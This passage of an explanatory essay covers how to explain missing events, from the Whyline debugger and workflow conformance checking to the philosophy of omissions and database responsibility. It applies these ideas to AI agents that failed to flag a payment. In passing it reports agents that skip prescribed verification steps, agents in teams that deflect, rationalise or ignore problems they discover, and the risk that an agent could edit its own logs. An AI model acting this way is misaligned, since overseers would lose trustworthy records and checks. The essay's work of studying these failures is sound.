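A programmer can also ask why something did not have an expected value, such as why a text field did not turn red. The Whyline then checks whether the code that sets it to red ran. If it did, a later instruction must have changed the colour again. If it did not, the seven reasons apply. The reviewer with the empty list of escalations likewise had to determine whether the system never produced a result or produced one and then lost it.

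### What the Whyline's user studies measured

Ko and Myers compared people who used the Whyline with people who did not on four sets of tasks. The last two sets came from bug reports for ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code.

| Task | People with and without the Whyline | With the Whyline | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a Pac-Man game with six parts in 90 minutes | 5 and 4 | 3.2 parts finished on average | 2.25 parts |
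| Find why a painting program draws in the wrong colour | 9 and 18 | Median of 4 minutes | Median of 10 minutes |
| Remove a checkbox from ArgoUML | 10 and 10 | 10 people succeeded | 3 people |
| Find why a drop-down list in ArgoUML leaves out some entries | 10 and 10 | 4 people succeeded | None |

In the Pac-Man study, six debugging problems came up both with and without the Whyline, and people using it solved them almost eight times as fast on average. One problem involved an instruction to resize Pac to zero, which Alice ignores. It took 330 seconds to diagnose without the Whyline and 38 seconds with it.

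These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. In the first two rows, the participants without the Whyline came from earlier studies, so assignment to groups was not random, and Ko and Myers kept improving the Alice version between sessions. The difference in the painting task is still striking, because most of the Whyline users called themselves novices and the comparison group called themselves experts. The ArgoUML study compared groups with similar skills, but it had only 20 participants and two bugs, and Ko and Myers say that broad claims would need more kinds of faults.

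Only some of the evidence concerns absences. The wrong colour and the unwanted checkbox both appeared on the screen. The incomplete drop-down list is a missing answer of the kind database users complain about, and six of the ten people with the Whyline failed to explain it within the 30-minute limit. In the Pac-Man study, 19 of the 24 questions were about why something did not happen, and the participants found the answer useful for 16 of those. The first participant, whose version could not handle such questions, called it "useless".

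The Whyline also depends on having the complete program. Its answer that no code calls a method is wrong if the call is in a file that the program never loaded, or if the program makes an indirect call that the analysis cannot detect. The Whyline is therefore making the closed-world assumption about code. The problem is worse in languages such as JavaScript, where a variable can hold any type of value, because it is hard to tell from the text which method a call will reach.

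Recording everything also limits runs to a few minutes. Interactive programs ran 2 to 8 times slower under recording, and programs like compilers 10 to 20 times slower, so a company would not leave recording on in a payment system from Monday to Friday. Like Y!, the Whyline cannot determine what the programmer intended, such as whether Ellen wanted Pac to shrink after eating the big dot.

### The plan and the record of a run

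A workflow is a chain of steps that a system or an organisation carries out in a set order. The steps may be programs by different people, services on other people's machines, or tasks for staff. A workflow can have a plan and a separate record of each run. The plan, which researchers call prospective provenance, lists the steps, their order and any conditions on them. The record, which they call retrospective provenance, lists which steps ran, when, and on which data.

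Suppose the company handles each invoice in four steps. Here are the plan and the record for one invoice:

```
plan                       record of one run

receive the invoice        09:02  received the invoice
check it against the order
approve it                 09:40  approved it
pay it                     11:15  paid it
```

The gap in the right-hand column appears only because the plan is shown next to it. The actual record has three consecutive entries. Workflow systems make an entry when a step starts or finishes, so a step that never starts leaves no entry. The record would be identical if the company had no checking step. Y! fills such gaps using the network's rules, and in a workflow the plan takes the place of those rules.

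The investigator must compare the run with the plan that was in force at the time. If the company introduced the invoice check last week, a run from last month without it missed no required step. If only invoices over 10,000 require the check, the investigator must also know the invoice amount at 09:02, before any later correction.

Even with all of this, comparing the two documents shows only that the check did not run. The system may have crashed after the first step and been restarted at the wrong place, or an employee may have approved the invoice by hand. The Whyline's table of reasons would be a good list of things to look for, but a record of completed steps seldom has enough detail to show which reason applies.

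### Steps that nobody can read

The record also contains little about what happened inside the steps that did run. According to *Understanding provenance black boxes*, workflow systems store provenance that includes the datasets and processes, so a run can be rebuilt from it. But people often can't tell from this provenance what happened to the data, because the processes are black boxes.

This is a problem for Chapman and Jagadish's method, which follows a row through a step by assuming that the step keeps the attributes (the columns) of its input. Many steps don't keep them. Suppose the company sends each payment to an outside service that returns a risk grade from A to E, and a later step passes only the payments graded E to the reviewer. On Friday the list is empty, and she asks why it contains no payments graded E. The payments table has no column for grades, so no input row contains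 a grade of E for the method to trace.

Belhajjame (2018), in *On Answering Why-Not Queries Against Scientific Workflow Provenance*, drops this assumption, and looks for inputs that would have led to the missing output. When nobody can read a step's code, an investigator can find such inputs only by running the step on trial values. In the example, the reviewer could send the service payment p3, the 30,000 to Cole, several times with one detail changed each time:

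| Trial input | Grade |
|---|---|
| 30,000 to Cole, as recorded | C |
| 60,000 to Cole | C |
| 30,000 to Cole, with a foreign bank account | E |

She now knows one input that would have produced an E, and can go back to the previous step and ask why the account was recorded as domestic. If it really was domestic, the service worked correctly when it produced no E.

Probing of this kind gives weaker answers than reading the rules. Y! can use a network's rules to establish that a missing event could not have occurred given certain inputs, but a thousand trials without an E do not rule out that another trial would produce one. A trial also shows what the service does but not why, so the reviewer cannot tell whether all foreign accounts get an E or only those of unregistered vendors. She needs more trials to find out, and each extra detail that might matter multiplies the number of combinations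 to test.

The service may also have changed since Monday, or may grade the same payment differently from one run to the next. Repeating the recorded input first, as in the top row of the table, is a basic precaution against both, although one matching grade proves little if the service has a random element. Other steps are not safe to repeat. Running the payment step again would send the money twice, unless the company has a test copy to run instead.

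### Lining up a log with a process model

A person can compare a plan with a record by eye for one invoice with four steps. For thousands of runs and plans with many branches, researchers in process mining, which uses the logs of computer systems to study how organisations work, have developed conformance checking. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, describes this as replaying history on a model. The model is the plan in a form that a program can execute, and the history is a log that lists the recorded activities for each case.

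An early version that assigned costs to deviations, *Conformance checking using cost-based fitness analysis* (2011), reported which activities people had skipped and which they had inserted. The usual method today pairs the log with a run of the model in an alignment, which has three kinds of step, or "move":

- In a synchronous move, the log and the model have the same activity.
- In a log move, the log has an activity that the model does not allow at that point.
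- In a model move, the model needs an activity for which the log has no entry.

For the invoice, the model is receive, check, approve, pay, and the log is receive, approve, pay. The best alignment is this one, where the dash marks the gap:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | receive | – | approve | pay |
| Model | receive | check | approve | pay |

*Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) explains that, by default, a synchronous move costs 0 and any other move costs 1, so this alignment costs 1. One of the many other possible alignments matches nothing, treats all three log entries as insertions and all four activities in the model as skipped, and costs 7. The lowest-cost alignment has the fewest deviations, and here its only deviation is one skipped check.

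The two costs also give a score for the whole case. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the best alignment's cost to the worst's, which here is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. An invoice that was received, checked and approved but never paid would get the same score, so the score alone cannot distinguish a missing check from a missing payment, which is a very different problem.

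Finding the best alignment, which pairs the log with the model run closest to it, can take a lot of computation because a model with branches or loops allows many runs. *I Will Survive* (2022) proposes a faster method for logs that are still growing. It compares the mismatch between a run and the log to an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turn one text into another.

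Whether the skipped check counts as a deviation depends on the model. If the model made the check optional, the same log would match it without any deviation, and the program would report nothing. The program would also report nothing if the company had no written plan and used process mining to derive the model from its own logs, in a department where nobody ever did the check. A model move shows only that the log has no entry for the check, which the clerk may have done on paper.

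Researchers have begun to apply conformance checking to AI agents, which can give a correct final answer even after skipping a required step. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts the method to agents' tool calls. In a benchmark modelled on businesses' identity checks on customers, *One Step at a Time* (2026) found that an agent reached 31–49% of its correct answers without using any of the prescribed verification tools. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) detected every skipped step they had planted when they had a written list of the exact duties for each request.

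### How the costs choose the missing step

In the invoice example, the costs do not affect which step is missing. The log contains no check and the model always requires one, so every alignment includes the skipped check. The costs matter when the same log can be explained in several ways.

Suppose the model requires either a check against the order or a phone call to the vendor, and the log contains neither. An alignment that reports a skipped check and one that reports a skipped call are equally good, because each has one deviation. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) gives an example of such a tie and notes that finding one of the best alignments is often sufficient. One is enough to measure how far a log departs from a model, but it could lead an investigator to ask why nobody called the vendor when company practice was always to check against the order.

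An analyst can break the tie by setting different costs, and *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025), for instance, defines separate costs for model moves and log moves. The effect is easy to misjudge. Take an invoice that somebody approved first and checked afterwards, so that the log is receive, approve, check, pay. Two alignments are plausible:

| What the alignment reports | Total if every deviation costs 1 | Total if a skipped check costs 5 |
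|---|---|---|
| Check missing before the approval, and an extra check after it | 2 | 6 |
| Extra approval before the check, and approval missing after it | 2 | 2 |

An analyst who considers checks especially important might give a skipped check the high cost of 5. The program would then report the approval as missing and avoid reporting skipped checks wherever it could, which is the opposite of what she intended. The costs have to express how unlikely a deviation is, not how serious it is.

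Setting the costs by hand is also error-prone and can lead to alignments that are not the most probable explanation, according to *History-based construction of log-process alignments for conformance checking*. The paper proposes computing the costs from past runs instead. If staff had often skipped the phone call and almost never the check, a skipped call would have a low cost, and the program would report that. This should improve the guess in ordinary cases, but the first time somebody deliberately bypassed the check, the program would wrongly report a skipped call.

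## Which of many absences counts as the cause

An alignment picks a missing step by its penalty, and Y! picks the missing fact with the simplest explanation. Both choose one of several absences for convenience, which does not show that it was the cause.

Philosophers illustrate the difficulty with a simple example. A gardener agrees to water a plant while its owner is away, but he forgets and the plant dies. Most people would say his failure to water it caused its death. The simplest argument for this is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if some condition had been different: if he had watered the plant, it would have lived. But it would also have lived if the Queen had watered it, so by the same test her failure to water it was a cause too, and so was everyone else's.

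Beebee (2004) shows how many absences the plain counterfactual test counts as causes. In her example, a woman called Flora usually waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour. She stops, and they die. They would have survived if the roof had leaked on them during a rainstorm, or if a cow had got into the house and knocked a glass of water over them. On the plain counterfactual test, the absence of the leak and the absence of the cow are therefore causes just as much as Flora's failure is. An investigator who asks why nobody raised an alarm has the same problem, because on this test everyone who could have raised it and didn't is a cause.

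### Whether an absence can cause anything

Beebee avoids the problem by denying that absences cause anything. She takes causation to be a relation between events, and Flora's failure to water the orchids is not an event. A series of events inside the plants killed them. It is still true that the orchids died *because* Flora failed to water them, since an explanation can give information about an event's causes without naming one. Here the information is that Flora did not water the plants, and that they would have taken up the water and lived if she had.

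It is equally true that the orchids died because the Queen did not water them. Beebee accepts that both explanations are true, but argues that whether an explanation is adequate depends on why somebody asked for it. Mentioning the Queen would mislead someone who wants to know whom to blame. In such cases, people mistake an irrelevant explanation for a false one.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, doubts that relevance can explain so much. In her example, Barry has promised to water Alice's plant, and Carlos lives in Australia and has never heard of it. If asked, Alice would sincerely deny that Carlos's not watering the plant caused its death, so she is not leaving him out only because he is irrelevant. McGrath directs this argument at philosophers who count every such absence as a cause and say that most are merely inappropriate to mention, but it also counts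 against Beebee, who must attribute a similar error to Alice. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* rejects several arguments for Beebee's view that absences are not causes, including those from physics and from parsimony about what exists.

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* counts absences as causes in one sense of the word. It separates dependence, where one event would not have occurred without another, from production, where one event helps to bring the other about. The heat produced the plant's death, and the death depended on the gardener's not watering it. Likewise, a clerk's entry and a bank transfer produced the payment of 30,000 to Cole, and the payment depended on nobody's having stopped it. But the plant's death depends on the Queen's inaction as much as on the gardener's, so the distinction offers no way to choose between them.

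### What was supposed to happen

The obvious difference between the gardener and the Queen is that he was supposed to water the plant. McGrath makes this difference part of her definition of causation by omission, after trying several ways to avoid or narrow it.

Her first alternative is to pick the omission of the act that came closest to happening. Her counterexample is Larry, who promises to water people's plants because he enjoys seeing them die. He was never going to water Alice's plant, while a neighbour called Andrew nearly walked past her window and would have noticed the drooping leaves. Andrew came much closer to saving the plant, but Larry's failure is still the cause. Moral duty alone can't be the test either, because an alarm clock that does not ring can make somebody late, and clocks have no duties. Reasonable expectation also fails as a test. If Larry fakes evidence that innocent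 Iris will do the watering, it becomes reasonable to expect her to, but her failure doesn't become a cause of the plant's death.

McGrath defines "normal" broadly, as what is supposed to happen by some standard. People are supposed to keep promises, clocks to ring at the set time, hearts to pump blood, and rain to come in April. An omission then causes an event if the omitted act would have prevented the event and, had anything prevented it, it would have been normal for an act of that kind to do so. This definition includes the cases of Barry, Larry and the clock but excludes those of Carlos and the Queen.

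Standards can conflict, though, and McGrath requires only that one standard in force make the omitted act normal. Suppose the company's written policy tells the purchasing department to question payments to unregistered vendors, but in practice a finance clerk has always done it. Neither questioned p3, so both failures count as causes. The investigator may want that result, but she would also have to count anyone covered by an old rule that nobody had thought to repeal.

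Beebee considers a similar definition and grants that it describes how people talk. Football supporters blame an attacker, not the goalkeeper, for failing to reach a cross, even though the goalkeeper would also have scored if he had somehow reached it. Beebee objects that causes would then depend on human norms, and on which norms one applies. If Flora always drops her favours after about a month, nobody can say whether her stopping on day 30 was normal, so nobody could say whether it caused anything. McGrath answers that not all the norms are human, since some come from biology and the weather. That answer helps with hearts and rain, but less with the company, which sets all its own standards.

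### Ranking what might have happened

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, separate facts about dependence from judgements about what is normal, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. They describe a situation with variables and equations. For a neighbour who leaves some flowers unwatered in hot weather, the variables are whether the weather is hot, whether he waters the flowers, and whether they die. Nobody disputes these variables or the equation, which is that the flowers die if it is hot and he does not water them.

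They then add a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are, where each world is a combination of values for the variables. To show that something caused the death, one must find a world at least as normal as the actual one where changing it saves the flowers. If several causes pass, the best is the one whose world is the most normal.

Halpern and Hitchcock list four views in the literature about the neighbour's omission and say that suitable rankings can accommodate all of them. By my working, the rankings below do so. They compare the actual world with one where the weather was cool and one where the neighbour watered the flowers.

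| View of the neighbour's omission | Cool weather | Neighbour waters |
|---|---|---|
| It is not a cause (Beebee) | More normal | Less normal |
| It is a cause like any other (Lewis) | Equally normal | Equally normal |
| It is a cause of a secondary kind (Hall) | More normal | Equally normal |
| It depends on whether he was supposed to water them (McGrath) | More normal | More normal if he was, less normal if he was not |

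The table shows that the scheme can reproduce every view, so it doesn't help an investigator decide between them. Two people who agree about every fact can rank the worlds differently and so name different causes. Halpern and Hitchcock expect the complaint that this makes causation subjective and vague, and reply that the equations remain objective. They regard naming *the* cause of a past event as a more specialised activity, often concerned with moral or legal responsibility, and see nothing wrong with letting values influence it. People can also argue about a ranking, as when a lawyer has to defend her claims about what a defendant should normally have done.

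The choice of which absence counts as the cause needs to be open to argument. Psychological studies have found that people are more likely to judge that an action caused an outcome if the action broke a policy, and more likely to judge that somebody caused a bad outcome if they already think badly of that person. An investigator who distrusts one member of staff is therefore liable to judge that person's silence to be more of a cause than anybody else's.

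Philosophy is unlikely to settle which absence counts as the cause. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews the main theories, from laws of nature to causal models, and concludes that none completely reduces causation to something else.

### Causes and responsibility in databases

*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) applies the same family of definitions to database queries. Instead of using the ranking, it has the user divide the tuples into those held fixed, like the trusted tables of the data-based methods, and those that can change and can be causes.

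For a result that exists, an open tuple is a cause if removing it makes the result disappear, possibly after the removal of some other open tuples first. The fewer other removals it takes, the more the tuple counts. Its responsibility is

```
responsibility  =  1 / (1 + the fewest other changes needed)
```

so a tuple that makes the difference on its own has responsibility 1, and one that needs two other changes has 1/3. A tuple that never makes a difference has 0.

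In their example, a user asks a film database for the genres of all films directed by somebody named Burton. She means Tim Burton, who is known for dark fantasy, so the answer "Musical" surprises her. That answer comes from six films by three different Burtons. *Sweeney Todd*, the only musical by Tim, has responsibility 1/3, because the answer depends on it once the other two directors are removed from the database. *Manon Lescaut*, one of three musicals by Humphrey Burton, has only 1/5. The three directors have 1/3 each, so they appear at the top of the list with *Sweeney Todd*, and the user can see that her query was ambiguous.

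For a missing result, the definition is reversed. All the existing tuples are held fixed, and the candidate causes are a list of tuples that might be missing. A candidate is a cause if adding it produces the result, possibly after adding some others.

Payment p3, the 30,000 to Cole, is the simplest case. The definition, like Artemis, needs a list of unmuted vendors in place of the mute list, and Cole is on the unmuted list. If only the register can change, adding Cole to it produces the escalation with no other change. The missing registration therefore has responsibility 1/(1 + 0), or 1.

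That responsibility depends on what the reviewer held fixed. If the payments table could change too, the unwanted second row sending p3 to Acme would also have responsibility 1. The choice makes a bigger difference for the fifth payment, of 6,000 to Cole. If both the amount and the register can change, Cole's missing registration has responsibility 1/2, because the amount would have to change too. If the amount is fixed, the missing registration has responsibility 0, because 6,000 is under the limit.

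### What is cheap to compute

For any query that only combines conditions with "and", the time needed to find the causes grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data, and a program can find them by running another query. Computing each cause's responsibility can be much harder.

| | Rule uses each table once | Rule uses some table twice or more |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Cheap | Cheap |
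| Responsibility for a result that exists | Cheap for some rules, NP-hard for the rest | NP-hard in general |
| Responsibility for a missing result | Cheap | Cheap |

For a result that exists, a tuple's responsibility can be computed quickly if the tables form a chain, each sharing columns with the next, or if a permitted rewriting turns them into one. Meliou and colleagues treat the tuples as pipes in a network and look for the smallest set of pipes whose removal stops the flow, which known algorithms can do quickly. The problem is hard when the tables form a ring. Suppose the company raises a fraud alert when a clerk has approved a vendor, the vendor is paid into some account, and the same clerk opened that account. Each of the three tables shares a column with the other two, and if tuples in all three can count as causes, computing a tuple's responsibility for an alert is NP-hard. If the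 company trusts its list of vendors' accounts and holds it fixed, the computation is fast again.

Finding the responsibility of each cause of a missing result always takes little computation, even with trillions of failed derivations as in the Airbnb example, because it does not require the whole list. Producing a missing result takes only one successful derivation, whereas removing a result means breaking every derivation that supports it, and a larger database may hold more of them. If the rule draws on *m* tables, one derivation needs at most *m* new tuples, so a cause never needs more than *m* − 1 others beside it. The escalation rule draws on three tables once the mute list has been turned round, so for each candidate cause a program would need to try adding at most two other tuples. With 1,000 possibly missing tuples, that means about half a million combinations per candidate, which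 a computer can check quickly.

*Query-Answer Causality in Databases (2015)* calls the causes of missing answers a rather simple variation on the causes of existing ones. The variation is simple once someone has provided a list of possibly missing tuples. Meliou and colleagues leave producing that list to earlier methods, such as that of Huang and colleagues.

### When any one of several agents could have raised the alarm

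Suppose the company has five AI agents handling payments, and a flag (a report that something is wrong) from any of them would have stopped p3. None of them raised a flag, and the investigator wants to know which agent's silence was the cause.

This answer follows from the definition given by Meliou and colleagues, though it does not come from their papers. The possibly missing tuples are the five flags. Adding any one agent's flag sets off the alarm with no other change, so that agent's responsibility is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The calculation does not depend on the number of agents, so with *n* agents the measure gives each of them responsibility 1 and does not distinguish between them. If the list of possible flags included one from the Queen, she would have responsibility 1 too.

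Suppose the company acts only if it receives at least *k* flags. One agent's flag then makes the difference when exactly *k* − 1 others have been sent. With fewer, the company still wouldn't act, and with more, it would have acted anyway. At least *k* − 1 other changes are therefore needed, so each agent has responsibility 1/(1 + *k* − 1), or 1/*k*. If some agents did send flags and the investigator holds those fixed, only the number of flags still needed to reach *k* matters. With five agents, the results are as follows:

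| Flags needed | Flags sent | Responsibility of each silent agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/5 |

These numbers add up to 5 in the first row, so they are not shares of blame. They can also change when no agent's behavior does. If the company raised the number of flags it requires from one to three, every silent agent's responsibility would fall to a third. The measure also treats sending a flag differently from not sending one. If all five agents had sent flags when one was enough, each would have had responsibility 1/5 for the alarm, because the alarm would depend on any one flag only if the other four were removed.

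*WHY SO? or WHY NO?*, by Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, has an example with the same pattern, using numbers in place of agents. The values in a table add up to 150, and two tuples, worth 10 and 50, are missing from it. Their method gives each missing tuple responsibility 1 for the sum falling short of 160, since adding either one would be enough. Each gets responsibility 1/2 for the sum falling short of 210, since reaching that total takes both.

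The order in which agents act can sometimes distinguish the cause from the other absences. For a chain of steps, the same paper's definition agrees with Chapman and Jagadish and counts only the step that dropped the row. Similarly, if one agent passes suspicious payments to a second, which decides whether to send a flag, and the first fails to pass a payment on, that omission is the cause, even if the second wouldn't have flagged the payment either. This works only where the agents act in a fixed order and the record shows it, so it can't separate five agents that all see the same payment at the same time.

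### Who had a duty, and what stays fixed

To separate the agents, the investigator needs information that the definition leaves out, including a list of who had a duty to act. If the company had assigned payments over 25,000 to agent 4, then only agent 4's flag belongs among the possibly missing tuples, and the other four drop out in the same way as Carlos and the Queen. The list can also show that the arrangement itself was at fault. If the company needed three flags to stop a payment but had told only two agents to look for problems, even flags from both could not have stopped it, so each of the two has responsibility 0.

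The other thing is a decision about which conditions to hold fixed. Assume that sending a flag has conditions of its own:

```
flag(A, P)  if  payment P reached agent A
            and agent A judged P suspicious
```

Payment p3 reached agent 2, which found nothing wrong with it. It never reached agent 4, because somebody had misconfigured that agent's inbox, so agent 4 made no judgement about it. One flag would have been enough. The responsibilities depend on whether the investigator treats the deliveries as open to change.

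| Missing fact | Only judgements open | Judgements and deliveries open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 judged p3 suspicious | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 4 judged p3 suspicious | 0 | 1/2 |
| Payment p3 reached agent 4 | Held fixed | 1/2 |

Agent 2 ranks first in both columns, but it did not have the duty. If the investigator considers only agent 4, as the company's assignment suggests, and holds the deliveries fixed, she finds no cause. If she lets the deliveries vary, she finds two causes, one of which leads her to the person who set up the inbox.

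Duty and fixed conditions are also connected. Beebee cites the lawyer Jane Stapleton's example of a drug whose harmful side effects nobody could have foreseen. Stapleton argues that it would be silly to say the manufacturer's failure to warn people caused their injuries, but sensible if the manufacturer knew of the risk or should have found out. Likewise, whether agent 4 failed in a duty over p3 depends on whether it was supposed only to judge the payments that reached it, or also to notice when a payment over 25,000 had gone out without reaching it.

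## Five conditions the method needs, tested on networks of AI agents

The ranking of agent 2 and agent 4 depended on a rule for when an agent sends a flag and a record of which conditions had failed. The example supplied both, but a company that wants to know why its real agents let the 30,000 payment to Cole go through has to obtain them itself.

The argument that it can is short. Agents receive messages, act on them and send messages to each other, as machines in a network do. Y! can explain why a web server received no requests, so a similar program should be able to explain why a reviewer received no flag. This works only if five conditions hold:

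1. The record is complete.
2. The investigator can list every way in which the missing event could have come about.
3. The same inputs always lead to the same action.
4. The investigator knows who could have sent the missing message, and through which channels.
5. Somebody had stated that the event should happen, and by when.

### What a trace of an agent leaves out

Developers already record much of what agents do, mostly to find faults. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes five products for this (LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix, AgentOps and Weave), which concentrate on events inside the agent application, such as calls to a model or a tool. An open standard, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which was still in development in 2026, specifies what to record for each span, or timed step of a trace. By default, this includes the type of operation, the model, the amount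 of text read and written, and the name of any tool. The text itself is left out unless a developer turns on its recording, because it is often large and may contain sensitive information.

Suppose that agent 2 used a tool to look up a vendor before it let payment p3 through.

| What the reviewer wants to know about agent 2 | Default record | Record with text switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Which model it called, and when | Yes | Yes |
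| Whether it used the lookup tool | Yes | Yes |
| Which vendor it looked up, and the result | No | Yes |
| Its instructions | No | Yes |
| The messages it read and wrote | No | Yes |

She learns from the default record that agent 2 looked up a vendor, but not whether the vendor was Cole or whether the register had an entry.

Traces still have gaps when they record the text. According to *AgentSight* (2025), tools that trace an application cannot detect what happens outside its process. If an agent starts another program and that program sends an email, the trace may not include the email. Tools that monitor the operating system would detect the action but not its purpose. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that standard spans do not capture how up to date an agent's memory was, so an outdated entry read at step 3 may cause a failure at step 18 with nothing to connect the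 two. Records may also be scattered. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request from one agent to the next has to join the logs.

Most of this is a matter of engineering and money. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) recorded each agent's identity, the messages between agents and the decisions of guardrails (checks that allow or block an action), and a typical run took only tens to a few hundred spans. A company that considers the text too sensitive for its ordinary logs can store it separately under stricter access, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems that handle sensitive data. The trace design in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) has a cheaper option, which is to record a hash of the prompt, a short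 code computed from the text that nobody can turn back into the text. If the company still has the invoice and the instructions, it can hash them and check whether agent 2 received exactly that text.

A record with gaps is also much less dangerous if its gaps are marked. Y! marks the entries it has deleted, and *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that runs agents, checks its own records and identifies missing evidence. The closed-world assumption then applies only where the record is complete.

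Somebody could also alter the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that the descriptions of the recording systems reported no protection against later changes. The review was selective, and a system may have protection that its description omits. But an agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its log might be able to edit the log, so an investigator should find out who could write to it.

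### The half of the rule that is inside the model

Listing the ways in which a flag could have come about requires a rule. For an agent, a reasonable one has four parts:

```
flag(A, P)  if  evidence that payment P is wrong reached agent A
            and A recognised the problem
            and A had a channel for reporting it
            and A chose to report it
```

"Recognised" and "chose" are shorthand for whatever happens inside the model between its input and its output.

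With a full record, the investigator can look up the evidence and the channel, but she has to read the evidence condition strictly. If the vendor register was in a shared folder that agent 2 never opened, it did not reach agent 2. If agent 1 had the payment and agent 3 had the register, each had half the evidence and neither could have flagged p3. A careless investigator might conclude that both agents failed to recognise the problem, when the actual fault was that nobody had put the two facts together.

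Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that such divisions matter. They had teams of nine agents, each team running on a single model, write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. One agent managed the project and the other eight wrote a module each. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but the data made it impossible to do both. With the three models that showed the largest gaps, the share of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs written by a single agent. With the other two models, the difference was 5 points or less.

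Responsibility could lapse at two stages, discovery and action. An agent that writes one module may never run the whole program, and so never discover that the program misses patients. An agent that does discover this may deflect the problem to others, rationalise it or ignore it. Under the rule for flags, a lapse in discovery means that the evidence never arrived or the agent did not recognise it, and a lapse in action means that the agent did not choose to act.

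To classify the runs, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and mark what the agents had done. Wang and colleagues call links identified this way "inferred", because a person or a model judged afterwards that they were there. Software records "instrumented" links as they occur, and the agent itself reports "declared" ones. Evidence and channels can be instrumented, but recognition and choice can only be inferred or declared.

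Some older kinds of agent do not have this problem. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent runs on explicit lists of goals, beliefs and preferences, which a language model does not have. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses these lists to explain why such an agent fetched coffee from one place and not another, by naming the belief or preference responsible.

One reply is that an investigator can learn the conditions from behaviour instead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) presents a method for answering why-not questions about agents that follow trained policies rather than written rules. The method compares the situation in question with runs in which the agents completed the task, and finds the smallest set of missing conditions. For example, if agents 2 and 4 do not complete task C when only task A is done, the explanation might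 be that they may need task B first. For the payments, a similar comparison could show that agents flag payments to unregistered vendors only when the invoice is attached. That would be useful, but it concerns conditions outside the agent, so it would not determine whether agent 2 failed to recognise the problem or chose not to report it. The comparison also needs some runs in which agents flagged a payment.

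### When the same inputs can lead to different actions

Wu and colleagues assume that a network's messages and outside inputs fully determine what happens in it. Without this assumption, their graphs would not be complete, because they could not rule out the missing event. A language model usually picks each piece of its output at random from a range of likely ones, so agent 2 might send a flag if it received the same text about p3 again. No list of its inputs is therefore complete in their sense unless the chance of a flag was zero.

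The investigator can restore the property by treating the model's output as one more outside input. The graph is then complete, but it ends with "agent 2's output contained no flag", which she already knew. The company could instead have tried to remove the randomness before p3 arrived. Many models accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes a seed only as making the same result "more likely".

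It is more useful to give up the yes-or-no answer and estimate how likely a flag was. This takes three steps:

1. Restore everything that agent 2 had in its input just before it let p3 through, with the same model and settings.
2. Replace its tools with stand-ins that return the recorded results, so that no rerun pays Cole again.
3. Run the agent many times from that point and count the runs in which it sends a flag.

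If agent 2 sends a flag in 90 of 100 reruns, its silence was bad luck, and a second agent with the same task would probably have caught the payment. If it sends a flag in only 2, its silence was typical, and the company should change the agent's instructions or the model. The measure of responsibility is the same in both cases.

Even 100 reruns without a flag would not rule one out, since an agent that flags p3 in 3% of runs has about a 1 in 20 chance of not flagging it in any of the 100.

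Reruns can also help to separate recognition from choice, if the investigator changes one thing at a time. Suppose that she gets these results:

| Version of agent 2's input | Flags in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 2 |
| With the added line "Cole is not on the register" | 4 |
| With the added instruction "Flag every payment to an unregistered vendor" | 68 |

Stating what to do about the problem made a large difference, while pointing it out made almost none. This suggests that agent 2 could have recognised the problem but did not treat it as something to report. If pointing out the problem had produced the 68 flags, the likelier explanation would have been that agent 2 failed to recognise it. The test does not fully separate these two explanations, because the instruction also draws attention to the register, and any added line hints that somebody thinks it matters.

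*Towards an Agent Operating System* notes that estimating a distribution over an agent's possible runs takes many runs, which a live system does not provide. Repeating runs offline solves this problem only if the company recorded the full text. Even then, the stand-ins have answers only for queries the agent made the first time, so a rerun in which agent 2 looks up a different vendor needs an invented answer. The provider may also have withdrawn the model.

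Changing the input can be harder than repeating it. For some customers and models, Anthropic returns an error if anyone has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block of the model's earlier reasoning. The investigator can remove the reasoning blocks to avoid the error, but her edited version then differs from the original in both the edit and the missing reasoning. Removing the blocks from the unedited version too would make the comparison fair, but that version would no longer reproduce the situation in which agent 2 stayed silent.

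### Fifty silent copies

More than one of the company's agents may have been able to flag p3. Suppose p3 passed through 50 agents, each with a 2% chance of flagging it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them flags it is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so seeing no flag would be unsurprising. If each has a 10% chance of flagging it, the chance of no flag is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. An investigator who believed the 10% figure would conclude that something had probably blocked the flags.

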